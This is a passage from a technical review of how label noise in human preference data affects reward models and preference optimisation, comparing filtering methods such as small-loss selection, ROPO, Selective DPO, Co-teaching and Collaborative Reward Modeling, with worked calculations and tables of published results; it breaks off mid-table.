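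The age of the labels mattered too. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues relabelled the model's responses with the majority answers of the original, untrained model. These were nearly as accurate as the current majority votes (33% correct, compared with 35%), but they delivered only 63% of the true update, while the current votes delivered 98%. This fits the earlier finding in image classification that filters work better when they refresh their decisions often.

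The training evidence is narrow. Each reward was tested in two 26-step runs, all using one model from a family that can improve even when the reward is unrelated to correctness. The cosines also describe raw updates, before the optimizer rescales them. Most importantly, the rewards came from votes rather than filtered human labels.

The calculation still applies to a reward model that filters its own labels. If the model misranks a few unrelated pairs and drops the labels that would correct them, training on other pairs may repair the mistakes. If it favours long answers everywhere, it drops corrective labels wherever the short answer is better. The dropped labels then all favour short answers, so other pairs are less likely to make up for their loss.

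### How much random noise an unfiltered model tolerates

If random errors mostly cancel, an ordinary reward model should still perform well with many of them, even without a filter. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets and concluded that performance held up until 30% to 40% of the labels were flipped.

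The models became less confident, but their rankings usually stayed the same. If people prefer a response 90% of the time, flipping 30% of the labels at random lowers that to 66%, which is closer to one half but still above it. Shen and colleagues found that their models' predictions also moved towards one half.

The reported figures also show substantial losses. With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. The worst result, 78.9%, was for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on HH-RLHF. If that model's peak accuracy was 65%, it would have dropped to about 51%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

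Later work gives a more mixed picture. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter reward model remained competitive under 25% random noise and stable when the ratings were systematically shifted. Some shared errors are harmless because they don't change which response is rated higher, as when a rater scores every response one point too high.

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) proves that, for DPO and related losses, the error can stay near zero at any noise rate ε safely below one half if the two kinds of example are well separated in the model's internal features. If they are poorly separated, the amount of data needed grows at least as fast as 1 / (1 − 2ε)², the same factor as in the bound for rDPO.

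A test of this used statements expressing two attitudes. Llama-3.1-8B separated examples about "acausal trades" (bargains between agents that can't communicate) by a distance of 18.3. It separated examples about removing safety precautions by only 5.1, and accuracy on these declined sooner as noise increased. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated both sets better and tolerated more noise.

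Label noise can also damage a reward model without reducing its accuracy much. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on HH-RLHF data with some labels flipped. For the smaller model, flipping 10% of labels reduced accuracy by 0.9 percentage points but changed which response it preferred in 11% of test pairs, compared with the model trained on the original labels. Since accuracy fell so little, almost as many of these changes must have agreed with the test labels as disagreed with them.

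The average score gap between preferred and rejected responses halved at 16% noise in the smaller model and 33% in the larger one. A smaller gap is harmless if every score shrinks in proportion, because the same response still scores highest, but in Wu's experiment the highest-scoring response changed. Each reward model was used to select the best of up to 64 responses to each prompt, and the reward model trained on the original labels then scored the selections. Those scores improved less as the noise increased. At 50% noise they didn't improve at all, although the noisy models' own scores kept rising as the number of responses grew.

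Even random label errors can leave a model with a shared mistake. At 50% noise the labels contain no information, but Wu's smaller model still tended to give longer responses higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.39. A filter based on such a model would start with a length bias that the annotators never had.

It also matters which pairs contain the errors. Wu flipped either the 30% of pairs with the largest score gaps or the 30% with the smallest. Flipping the large-gap pairs left the signal largely intact, but flipping the small-gap pairs nearly destroyed it. In the smaller model, flipping the small-gap pairs reversed 40% of rankings, while the same amount of random noise reversed 20%.

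### What real preference errors look like

Some errors in preference data are clearly systematic, though it is often hard to tell an error from a preference. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from the training data of several popular reward models. When only one response in a pair used a structured format such as a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

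Models trained on such data can turn a mild tendency into a strong one. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite responses to add one feature at a time. Preference models chose the version with more structure 89.5% of the time, and people mostly agreed. But on jargon and vagueness, the reward models contradicted the human majority on over half the pairs. Across five features, the average correlation between a feature and choices was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

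The length skew in the labels can be small. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) gives average lengths of 956 characters for chosen responses and 940 for rejected ones. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites findings that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight skew towards length, and that annotators also reward answers that match the user's beliefs. It also reports problems with treating length as pure error, since two methods that weakened the link between length and reward lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled failures on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

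*compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing chatbots, attributes many style effects to ordinary human judgement rather than annotation errors. Whether a shared taste for lists counts as an error depends, as with dissenting votes, on what the reward model is supposed to match.

Tiredness could produce scattered or shared errors. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people labelling the sentiment of texts. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9 in later batches, with a clear trend for two of the three. A tired preference rater might similarly keep clicking the response on the left. If the software randomizes the order of responses, those clicks act like random noise because they have no consistent relation to content. If the rater instead starts choosing the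 longer response, the errors consistently favor length.

Raters under the same strain might also share a bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that distressed raters could come to prefer immediate, unconditional validation. Suppose 20% of labels come from distressed raters, and distress raises their probability of choosing the validating response by 0.15. The average probability then rises by 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03, however many labels there are.

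Moving from 0.50 to 0.53 adds about 0.12 to the reward gap. In the idealised policy that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk analyse, this multiplies the odds of the favoured response by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With λ = 0.1, the odds more than triple. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that preference raters behave this way, and most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderation.

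Errors with a pattern can also do less harm than random ones. In a simple pole-balancing task, Li and colleagues used a small vision-language model as the judge, and 45.8% of its labels were wrong. The agent reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 with random errors at the same rate. Most of the judge's mistakes involved nearly identical images, where choosing the wrong one hardly affects the task.

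This is compatible with Wu's result for pairs with small score gaps. Wu reversed the labels on every such pair, so they were consistently wrong, and the test counted errors on close pairs as heavily as any others. A small score gap also doesn't prove that two responses are equally good, since a reward model can give similar scores to responses that differ in an important way.

### Filtering each kind of error

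Filters can still work when errors depend on content, as long as most labels on each kind of pair remain correct. Pan and colleagues flipped labels using a method from work on instance-dependent noise, so the chance of a flip probably varied from text to text. Several existing filters still did better than ordinary training. Robust DivideMix, a descendant of the two-network image method, reduced the error from 0.083 to 0.067 on HelpSteer and from 0.089 to 0.067 on PKU-SafeRLHF.

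Li and colleagues tested RIME on three simulated walking and running tasks with eight types of patterned noise. Some types depended on how similar the two clips were, some on how hard the robot worked its joints, and others on the reward model's uncertainty. Each combination of task and noise type gives one comparison with random noise at the same rate.

| Noise rate | Comparisons where RIME scored lower than with random noise |
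|---|---|
| 10% | 20 of 24 |
| 20% | 11 of 24 |
| 30% | 18 of 24 |
| 40% | 16 of 24 |

Patterned noise was therefore usually harder for RIME, but not reliably so, and many of the differences were smaller than the spread between runs.

Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that have no noise filter. RIME did not come first in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. If all four methods were equally good, each would not come first 75% of the time, so only the HalfCheetah result counts against filtering. SURF, which adds training labels predicted by its own reward model, often did worst. Li and colleagues suggest it amplifies label errors, which would be a form of confirmation bias.

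The greatest danger is shared errors that outnumber the correct labels on one kind of pair. Suppose the longer answer is worse in 300 of 1,000 pairs, and annotators wrongly prefer it in 200 of those 300 but make no other mistakes. The overall noise rate is 20%, but the rate on those 300 pairs is 67%.

Ordinary training also gets these pairs wrong, but not confidently: the probability of the right answer settles near 0.33. A filter that drops labels with a loss above 1 would then remove the 100 correct labels, which have a loss of 1.10, and keep the 200 wrong ones, which have a loss of 0.41. Training on the remaining labels pushes the probability towards zero. If careful annotators later add 200 correct labels on similar pairs, the unfiltered model has 300 correct labels against 200 wrong ones, and its probability of the right answer can recover to 0.6, whereas the filter removes the new labels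 too.

If the same 200 errors were scattered evenly, about 80% of the labels on every kind of pair would be correct. Self-filtering would then be much safer but also less necessary, because an ordinary model would usually learn the right ranking without it. Filtering can still be worthwhile when labels are scarce, because random errors take many labels to cancel out, or when the score gaps matter as well as the ranking.

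## Is a surprising label an error or a correction?

The loss on a label measures how surprising the label is to the model, but doesn't show why. The surprise has at least five possible causes, which need different treatment.

| Cause | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | The annotator clicked on the wrong response | Dropping or flipping the label |
| Hard case | One of two proofs has a gap that the model can't detect | A larger model, or leaving the pair out for now |
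| Rare case | The prompt is in a language that few training pairs use | Keeping the label and collecting more like it |
| Minority view | One annotator in four prefers the shorter answer | Recording the disagreement |
| Correction | The model wrongly favours long answers | Giving the label its full weight |

A short calculation shows what the loss leaves out. Suppose that, on some kind of pair, the annotator is wrong with probability ε and the model's ranking is wrong with probability m, independently. When they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, and the probability that it is the annotator is

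ε(1 − m) / [ε(1 − m) + m(1 − ε)]

If the annotator's error rate is ε = 0.2, the probability that a label contradicting the model is wrong is 83% when the model's error rate is m = 0.05, 50% when m = 0.2 and 20% when m = 0.5. A label that contradicts the model is probably wrong only if the model makes fewer mistakes than the annotator on that kind of pair.

The loss reflects the model's confidence, which matches m only if the model is well calibrated. When the model has made an early mistake, it isn't well calibrated on the affected pairs. In the hundred-pair example, the model gave the right answer a probability of 0.05, so a filter that used this figure would estimate an 83% chance of annotator error for each disputed label. In fact, m was 1 and every disputed label was correct.

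### Examples too hard for the model

Surprising labels can harm a model even when they are correct. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* that some preference pairs exceed a model's capacity and that training on them makes the model worse.

Gao and colleagues first checked that difficulty is a stable property of a pair. For 300 held-out pairs, they recorded the training step after which DPO's margin stayed above 0.4. Over 40 runs, with four models and ten training subsets for each, the models learned the pairs in much the same order. This measure requires a test after every update, so they replaced it with one that needs less compute. They split the dataset in half, trained a model on each half, and measured the loss on each pair under the model that hadn't seen it. They repeated this for three random splits and averaged each pair's losses. These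 averages correlated with the learning order at about 0.93.

A model that has never trained on a label can't have memorized it, so its loss on that label is a cleaner signal than the loss during training. The model can still learn a mistake from the half of the data it did train on.

The main experiment used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and two datasets, UltraFeedback and a smaller, high-quality one from Argilla, a data company. Each model trained on all the pairs in random order, all the pairs from easy to hard, or only the easiest 50% or 60%. The models did best without the hard pairs. Including them lowered the win rate by 9.4% on UltraFeedback. The order made little difference once the hard pairs were removed.

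The resulting method, Selective DPO, trains on the easiest half of UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2, it raised the length-adjusted win rate from 15.1% to 27.1% for a Mistral model and from 18.2% to 24.9% for a Llama model. Gao and colleagues chose the 50% share using the same test prompts, which probably inflates the results a little, but the gains are large.

To test whether the hard pairs were mislabelled, one experiment flipped the labels on the hardest 40% of Argilla pairs. Performance still dropped, so the paper concluded that label errors weren't the main cause. But the test is blunt, because if 30% of the hard labels were wrong, flipping all of them would leave 70% wrong. A more selective test flipped only the UltraFeedback labels that a separate reward model rejected, and this raised the two win rates by just 0.3 and 0.9 points.

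Larger models could learn from more of the hard pairs. On the Argilla data, the best share of pairs to keep was 64% for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and 81% for one with 14 billion. So some labels that a small model should skip are useful to a large one.

In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang and colleagues found a similar benefit for reward models. They sorted HH-RLHF pairs by their average loss over training and by how much that loss varied. A reward model trained on the half with low, steady losses produced a better policy than one trained on all the pairs. Pairs with highly variable losses included many that people also found hard to tell apart. Pairs with steadily high losses included both difficult pairs and wrong labels, so measuring the variation didn't separate those two.

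All four models did worse on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, after Selective DPO than after ordinary DPO. AlpacaEval 2 didn't show this harm from discarding the hard pairs.

| Model | DPO | Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 30.4 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.8 | 48.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.8 | 80.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44.4 | 43.7 |

Gao and colleagues explain the Mistral result in two ways. Mathematical pairs tend to be hard, so the filter removed many of them, and the model often gave correct answers in a chatty style that the test didn't accept. When they kept 60% of the data instead of 50%, the score recovered to 28.6, so the extra tenth, which the filter had ranked as too hard, evidently included pairs the model could learn from.

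### A method that treats surprise as noise

ROPO combines down-weighting with dropping. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, object that DPO gives the most influence to labels that contradict the model, which amplifies the wrong ones. If p is the probability that the model gives to the labelled winner, their loss has the push

4α / (1 + α)² × (1 − p)(1 + αp)

With ROPO's default of α = 14, the push is 0.34 at p = 0.9, about 1 at p = 0.5 and 0.28 at p = 0.01. A label at p = 0.01 therefore gets about a quarter of the push of one at p = 0.5, whereas under DPO it gets twice as much.

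This weighting wouldn't entrench the mistake in the hundred-pair example. At q = 0.05, the 100 labels give a total push of 28.6 towards the right answer, compared with 75 under cross-entropy, and q ends up near 0.98.

ROPO's filter is more dangerous. Between rounds of training, it drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss. Liang and colleagues derive this rule by minimizing the total loss over both the model and the choice of which 80% of the labels to keep. For any given model, the total is smallest when the labels with the lowest loss are kept. Since the total can't rise from one round to the next, they say the process is guaranteed to converge. But training can also reach a low loss by keeping only labels that agree with the model's mistakes, so convergence isn't evidence that the filter kept the right ones.

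For the same model, ROPO's loss ranks labels in the same order as DPO's, because both rise as p falls. So if ROPO sorts labels better, its weighting must have trained a better model. In a test on summaries, planted errors made up 60% of the fifth of pairs with the highest loss after ROPO training, and about 34% after DPO training. ROPO did better, but 40% of the labels it would have dropped were not planted errors.

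Liang and colleagues recognise that the filter may discard important prompts, such as one meant to reduce occupational discrimination. So for each dropped pair, ROPO has the model write new responses to the prompt. It labels each new response as worse than the two original ones and adds back the resulting pair with the lowest loss. This restores the prompt but not the annotator's choice between the original responses. The lowest-loss pair is also the one whose label best fits the model's existing preferences, so this step does not recover a correction that the filter removed.

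In the ROPO paper's own tests, with GPT-4 as the judge, ROPO beat DPO and three other methods in all 18 combinations of two models, three datasets and three noise levels. On the summaries, as the share of flipped labels rose from zero to 40%, the win rate against the reference answers fell from 79.0% to 75.8% for a Mistral model trained with ROPO, while it fell from 63.0% to 49.6% for the same model trained with DPO.

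The next table shows what each part contributed on UltraFeedback, again as win rates for Mistral.

| Version | Original labels | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.60 | 86.21 | 82.67 |
| ROPO's loss | 89.19 | 87.58 | 86.34 |
| Loss and filter | 89.44 | 88.20 | 88.07 |
| Loss, filter and new responses | 91.06 | 88.63 | 87.70 |

At 40% noise, the loss added 3.7 points and the filter added 1.7, although Liang and colleagues call the filter the most effective part. With the original labels, the loss and filter together did slightly worse than DPO.

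### ROPO on better labels

Two groups with competing methods have also tested ROPO. Cho and colleagues, who developed PLC-DPO, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on two datasets they considered comparatively clean, then again with some labels flipped. The table gives ROPO's average win rate on three test sets against DPO trained on the same labels, so 50 would be a draw.

| Labels | Nectar-60k | ORPO-mix-40k |
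|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.9 | 50.3 |
| 20% flipped | 56.5 | 62.0 |
| 30% flipped | 69.3 | 68.7 |

A higher win rate against DPO on noisier labels doesn't necessarily mean ROPO improved, because DPO was also trained on the flipped labels. On Nectar's original labels, ROPO won only 25.9% of comparisons with plain DPO. If few labels are wrong, a filter that always drops a fifth of all labels must drop mostly correct ones. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this risk of over-filtering.

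Yet ROPO roughly matched DPO on the original ORPO-mix labels, so the harm isn't general. On UltraFeedback without added noise, ROPO averaged 59.6 over three models and seven test sets, but it averaged only 39.0 on HH-Golden, a version of the HH data with better preferred responses. PLC-DPO, which flips some surprising labels, averaged 74.3 on HH-Golden, so discounting surprise can't be the whole explanation. The new responses might also do harm, because ROPO labels them worse than even the response the annotator rejected. If the model already writes better answers than the rejected one, these labels are wrong.

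*Two Minds Better Than One* reports the opposite trend for ROPO as a reward-model method. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, ROPO's average accuracy was 73.17% with the original labels, against 72.44% for ordinary training. With 20% of labels flipped, it was 69.66% against 67.82%. With 40% flipped, ROPO fell to 57.72%, well below the 63.40% of ordinary training. The damage was worst on RewardBench, a test unlike the training data, where the model trained on HH-RLHF scored 51.3% instead of 64.4%.

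HH-RLHF has many wrong labels to begin with. If a quarter of them are wrong, flipping 40% of all labels at random raises the share of wrong labels to 45%, and a model trained on them has little basis for telling which are right. ROPO can fail both when almost no labels are wrong and when nearly half are. Both groups had a reason to want ROPO to lose, and the group that proposed it had a reason to want it to win, so the results may depend heavily on how carefully each group tuned it.

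### Rare cases disappear first

A filter can also make some classes rare. Wei, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Bias in Sample Selection*, trained image networks on CIFAR-100 with 60% of the labels randomised. Each of the dataset's 100 classes has the same number of images, so no class was rare at the start. After small-loss selection, some classes had far fewer images left than others, and the gap widened as training continued.

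The cause is the same loop that entrenches a mistake. Some classes are harder for the network to distinguish, so the filter drops more of their correct labels, and the network then improves little on them. Wei and colleagues scored each class on how many correct labels the filter kept and how many wrong ones it let through. Between the 100th and 200th training passes, this score rose for the well-represented classes and fell for the depleted ones.

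Wei and colleagues also tried a filter that treats a label as suspect when the network's prediction for the image changes during training, and it produced the same imbalance. Both this filter and the small-loss rule depend on how well the network already handles a class. Random selection, which beat the small-loss rule in the mathematics experiments, at least shrinks every class by the same proportion.

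Part of their remedy is to sample the depleted classes more often. This gives more weight to the labels that survived, but it can't recover those the filter dropped. It is also harder to apply to preference pairs, which don't come sorted into classes. Someone would have to decide in advance which topics, languages or types of request to count, and wouldn't notice if the filter dropped pairs from any others.

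### Disagreement that isn't error

Filtering out high-loss labels can also remove minority views. Suppose annotators split three to one on every pair of a certain kind, and nobody has made a mistake. Ordinary training brings the model's probability for the majority's choice to about 0.75. Each majority label then has a loss of 0.29 and each minority label a loss of 1.39. A filter that drops labels with a loss above 1 removes every minority label, and further training pushes the probability towards 1, even though a quarter of annotators disagree.

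In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues examined pairs that annotators disagreed on and identified ten causes. The most common causes are below, and one pair can have several.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
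| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The last row covers pairs where a response contained something false or broken. Some annotators may have missed the problem and others may have thought it unimportant, so even this row isn't a count of annotators' mistakes. Sorting the causes is also partly a matter of judgement, and agreement among the researchers was moderate.

Standard reward models favor one response even when annotators disagree, before any filter is applied. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings, which run from 1 to 5. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.22 when they disagreed, and 1.34 when they strongly preferred opposite responses. If a model scores the responses in divided pairs this far apart, many honest votes will contradict its predictions and so count as surprising.

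PLC-DPO's tie option was meant for pairs like these, but its weight barely rises for them. On MultiPref, Cho and colleagues found an average tie weight of 0.081 when annotators were unanimous, 0.090 when they were divided and 0.100 when most called the pair a tie. The weights increase in the expected order and the differences are statistically clear, but the differences are too small to protect many minority votes.

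Zhang and colleagues instead trained reward models on every annotator's label and had them predict a range of rewards for each response. These models were much better than standard reward models at identifying pairs that annotators disagreed on, with an AUROC 0.16 higher. The method needs several labels for each pair, but dataset builders often publish only the majority's choice. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement.

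### A push that the robot can't explain

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem with a robot arm that carries a cup to a table. People teach the robot by guiding the arm through the task or by pushing it while it moves. The robot represents their goal as a set of weights, θ, on features of its path, such as speed, distance from the table and distance from a laptop.

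A person may want something that isn't on the list, such as keeping the cup away from their body. No choice of weights can then express that goal. Earlier methods still choose the weights that best fit the push, so the robot learns something the person never meant.

Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate a second quantity, β, which measures how well its goals explain what the person did. They assume that the probability of an action is proportional to

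e^(−β × cost of the action under θ)

At β = 0 the person acts at random, and at a very high β they nearly always choose the best action. With only two possible actions, this model is the Bradley-Terry formula with the score gap multiplied by β. If the person's choice scores 3 points lower than the alternative under some goal, the probability of that choice under that goal is 0.05 at β = 1 and 0.43 at β = 0.1. A low β makes almost any action unsurprising, but the action then provides almost no evidence about the goal.

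The robot estimates θ and β together. If some set of weights θ explains the action well, the robot becomes confident in those weights and in a high β. If none does, it infers a low β and its beliefs about the goal hardly change.

Twelve people guided the arm in the first experiment. When they kept the cup away from the laptop, which the robot had a feature for, ten of the twelve demonstrations led the robot to the right weights with a high β. When they kept the cup away from their bodies, which the robot had no feature for, β was low for every set of weights.

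Pushes need a faster calculation, because the robot has to respond while it is moving. Bobu and colleagues compare the push, u, with u*, the weakest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

β = k / [2λ(|u|² − |u*|²)]

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the assumed penalty on effort. When k = 7, λ = 1 and |u|² = 10, a |u*|² of 9 means the person has pushed efficiently, and β is 3.5. If |u*|² is 1, β is only 0.39. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes straight down. Twisting the cup upright may also lower it a little, but so inefficiently that lowering it was probably not the aim.

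The researchers used pushes whose purpose they knew to work out how likely a push with a given β is to concern a known feature. The robot then multiplies its usual update by roughly that probability. This down-weights some pushes, but the formula for β doesn't include the robot's current weights. A push can completely contradict the robot's current estimate of the goal and still produce almost the full update, as long as some other goal would explain it. The small-loss rule tests only whether a label fits the model's current predictions.

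In a user study, 12 people corrected either the height or the angle of a cup held by a robot, which sometimes lacked the relevant feature. When it lacked the feature, estimating β brought its path significantly closer to the one people had been told to teach. When it had the feature, estimating β made no significant difference. Participants also noticed less unintended learning, but they didn't rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. Without the relevant feature, the robot still couldn't learn the intended goal.

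### When a missing goal passes for noise

Bobu and colleagues warn that if the available goals explain the feedback fairly well, the robot will mistake a missing goal for slight noise. They call this perhaps the method's biggest limitation. In another experiment, people again kept the cup away from their bodies but started from a different position, and some of their paths also went around the laptop. From one such path, the robot concluded with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop.

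They expect this to get worse as the robot's set of possible goals grows, because some goal will nearly always fit. A reward model built on a large language model is an extreme case. It can fit almost any single label, so asking whether any reward function could explain that label is pointless. Bobu and colleagues propose collecting a lot of varied feedback, since a wrong goal that explains one push is unlikely to explain all the feedback.

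Whether learning less is the right response also depends on whether the person can repeat the correction. Someone standing beside a robot can push it again, and Bobu and colleagues suggest that in some settings the robot should stop and ask for clarification. They also want to explore switching to a richer set of goals when none of the current ones fits. When a reward model trains on stored labels, an annotator never finds out that it dropped a correction, so they can't repeat it. In that case, learning less is a reasonable way to limit the damage from a label that is probably wrong, but a poor way to treat one that might reveal a gap in the model, because the gap remains and nobody looks for it.

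Surprising labels are more informative as a group than individually. If annotators err independently 20% of the time, the chance that at least eight out of ten labels on one kind of pair are wrong is about 1 in 13,000. Random error is therefore a very poor explanation when eight out of ten labels contradict the model, but a filter that checks each label separately would drop all eight. Reviewing such clusters would take far less work than rechecking the whole dataset.

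A cluster can still have more than one cause. Annotators who share a weakness for long answers would produce the same pattern as annotators correcting a model that wrongly favours short ones. More labels from the same annotators won't distinguish the two cases, so the answers need to be judged by someone who doesn't share their mistakes or the model's.

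## Does a second model give independent evidence?

A second model could be that judge if its mistakes differ from the first model's. It is cheap to run and can check every label. It helps less the more often both models are wrong about the same pairs.

Suppose each model ranks 10% of pairs wrongly. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of pairs. If the models are identical, both are wrong on 10%. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for everything in between. With error rates p₁ and p₂, and a correlation of ρ between the errors,

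both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

With error rates of 10%, this comes to 1% + 9% × ρ. The table also shows the chance that a label is wrong when both models reject it, assuming the annotator errs 20% of the time, independently of the models. If only one model had checked the label and rejected it, that chance would be 69%.

| Correlation | Both models wrong | First model's mistakes that the second avoids | Chance that a label both reject is wrong |
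|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 18% | 73% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% | 69% |

These figures are averages over all pairs. Two models with a low overall correlation can still make the same mistake about one kind of pair, and for those pairs, every label that both models reject is correct.

### Two views of one example

Pairing learners goes back to co-training, which Blum and Mitchell proposed in 1998. In their example, two learners classify web pages. One uses the words on a page, and the other uses the words in links pointing to it. Both start from a few labelled pages. Each then labels the new pages it is most confident about, and those pages join the training set for both.

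The guarantee for co-training requires that each view be enough to classify a page and that the views be independent among pages of the same class. Under these conditions, the first learner's mistakes act as random noise in the second's training labels, and random noise mostly cancels out. If the same pages mislead both learners, the second can learn the first one's mistakes as a pattern.

Later methods for neural networks kept the two learners but dropped the separate views of the data. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) points out that co-training needs two independent sets of features, whereas its method gives both networks the same input. Any difference between the networks has to come from another source, usually their random starting weights.

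### Decoupling, Co-teaching and Co-teaching+

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2017), in *Decoupling "when to update" from "how to update"*, used the second network to decide which examples to train on:

1. Both networks predict the label of every example in a small batch.
2. The method keeps only the examples on which the predictions differ.
3. Both networks train on the recorded labels of those examples.

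Late in ordinary training, a network gets most examples right, so wrong labels cause a growing share of its updates. Decoupling avoids this by choosing which examples to train on without using their labels.

If two models both rank a preference pair wrongly, they agree on it, because only two rankings are possible. Decoupling updates only on disagreements, so it skips every such pair. If both models started the hundred-pair example at q = 0.05, the skipped pairs would neither strengthen nor correct the mistake.

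Malach and Shalev-Shwartz note that two identical networks would never update. They also prove that, on some data, a pair of linear classifiers with random starting weights is likely to finish with an error of at least 1/8, even if every label is correct. A few rounds of ordinary training beforehand gave much better results on the same data.

Han and colleagues objected that wrong labels occur throughout the data, including where the networks disagree. Co-teaching therefore adds the small-loss rule, but each network applies it on the other's behalf:

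1. Each network calculates its loss on every example in a batch.
2. Each selects the examples with the lowest losses.
3. Each trains on the examples that the other selected.

The share of each batch that the networks select for training falls over the first ten passes until it equals one minus the noise rate. With 20% noise, the share is 98% on the first pass and 80% from the tenth onward.

The hundred-pair example shows when this exchange can correct a mistaken model. Suppose model A starts at q = 0.05, model B starts at q = 0.8, and both drop labels with a loss above 1. B selects the 80 correct labels, which push A towards the right answer with strength 80 × 0.95 = 76. A selects the 20 wrong labels, which push B away from that answer with strength 20 × 0.8 = 16. If both learn at the same rate, A passes its tipping point of 0.37 while B is still at about 0.70. A then starts selecting correct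 labels too, and both models recover.

If B also starts at 0.05, each model gives the other the 20 wrong labels. The outcome is the same as with self-filtering.

The networks may also start out different and grow alike. Yu, Han and colleagues (2019), in *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?*, found that the predictions of two Co-teaching networks gradually converged, at which point the method amounts to one network filtering its own data. Networks trained only on their disagreements stayed apart. Co-teaching+ combines the two methods:

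1. Both networks predict the label of every example in a batch.
2. The method keeps only the examples on which the predictions differ.
3. Each network selects the lowest-loss examples from this smaller set.
4. Each trains on the examples that the other selected.

The table shows test accuracy reported by Han and colleagues on MNIST and by Yu and colleagues on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset of photographs in 200 classes. "Random" noise spreads the wrong labels across all the classes. "Paired" noise moves 45% of each class's labels to one other class.

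| Method | MNIST, 50% random | MNIST, 45% paired | Tiny-ImageNet, 50% random | Tiny-ImageNet, 45% paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.1 | 56.5 | 19.6 | 26.1 |
| One network filtering its own data | 90.1 | 80.9 | 35.5 | 26.2 |
| Decoupling | 81.2 | 58.0 | 22.6 | 26.1 |
| Co-teaching | 91.3 | 87.6 | 37.1 | 27.4 |
| Co-teaching+ | no figure | no figure | 41.2 | 26.5 |

Filtering the data accounted for most of the benefit on MNIST. With paired noise, a single network gained 24 points by filtering its own data, and adding a second network (Co-teaching) gained another 7. With random noise, the second network added about 1 point. In tests by Yu and colleagues, Co-teaching+ beat Co-teaching on MNIST with both kinds of noise, but they reported those results only in a plot.

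On Tiny-ImageNet with random noise, Co-teaching+, which keeps the networks different, beat Co-teaching by 4 points. With paired noise, Co-teaching did slightly better than Co-teaching+, and no method beat ordinary training by more than 1.3 points. Paired noise resembles preference data more closely, because all the errors on a given class favour a single wrong answer.

### Two reward models that choose each other's data

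Collaborative Reward Modeling (CRM) applies Co-teaching to preference pairs. Zhang and colleagues introduced it in *Two Minds Better Than One*. CRM trains two reward models together:

1. Before each pass, it sorts all the pairs by one model's reward margin, from largest to smallest, so that training goes from easy pairs to hard ones.
2. In each batch, each model selects the pairs with the lowest Bradley-Terry loss.
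3. Each model trains on the pairs that the other selected.
4. After training, the model that does better on held-out data becomes the final reward model.

Each model selects 80% of a batch, or 70% when the researchers have flipped 40% of the labels. In the main experiments, both were 3-billion-parameter Llama models, and all the added noise came from random label flips.

The next table averages five results from models trained on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and Skywork-Reward. The models were tested on RewardBench and, where available, on data similar to their training data.

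| Labels flipped | Ordinary training | CRM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.56 | 76.88 | 4.32 |
| 20% | 67.82 | 74.23 | 6.41 |
| 40% | 62.83 | 68.23 | 5.40 |

An earlier version of the paper reported 72.44 for ordinary training with 0% flips and 63.40 with 40%. One of the five results in the newer 40% average exactly matches a result for a different dataset with no flips, probably because of a copying error. Leaving that result out changes the gain only from 5.40 to 5.35.

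CRM also improved policies. Zhang and colleagues adapted it to DPO and had GPT-4 compare the policies' responses with reference answers. CRM's win rate averaged 76.28% across three tasks and three noise levels, versus 71.61% for robust DPO, the next-best method.

However, the gains on RewardBench are very uneven. The next table gives accuracy in its four categories.

| Training data | Method | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
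|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
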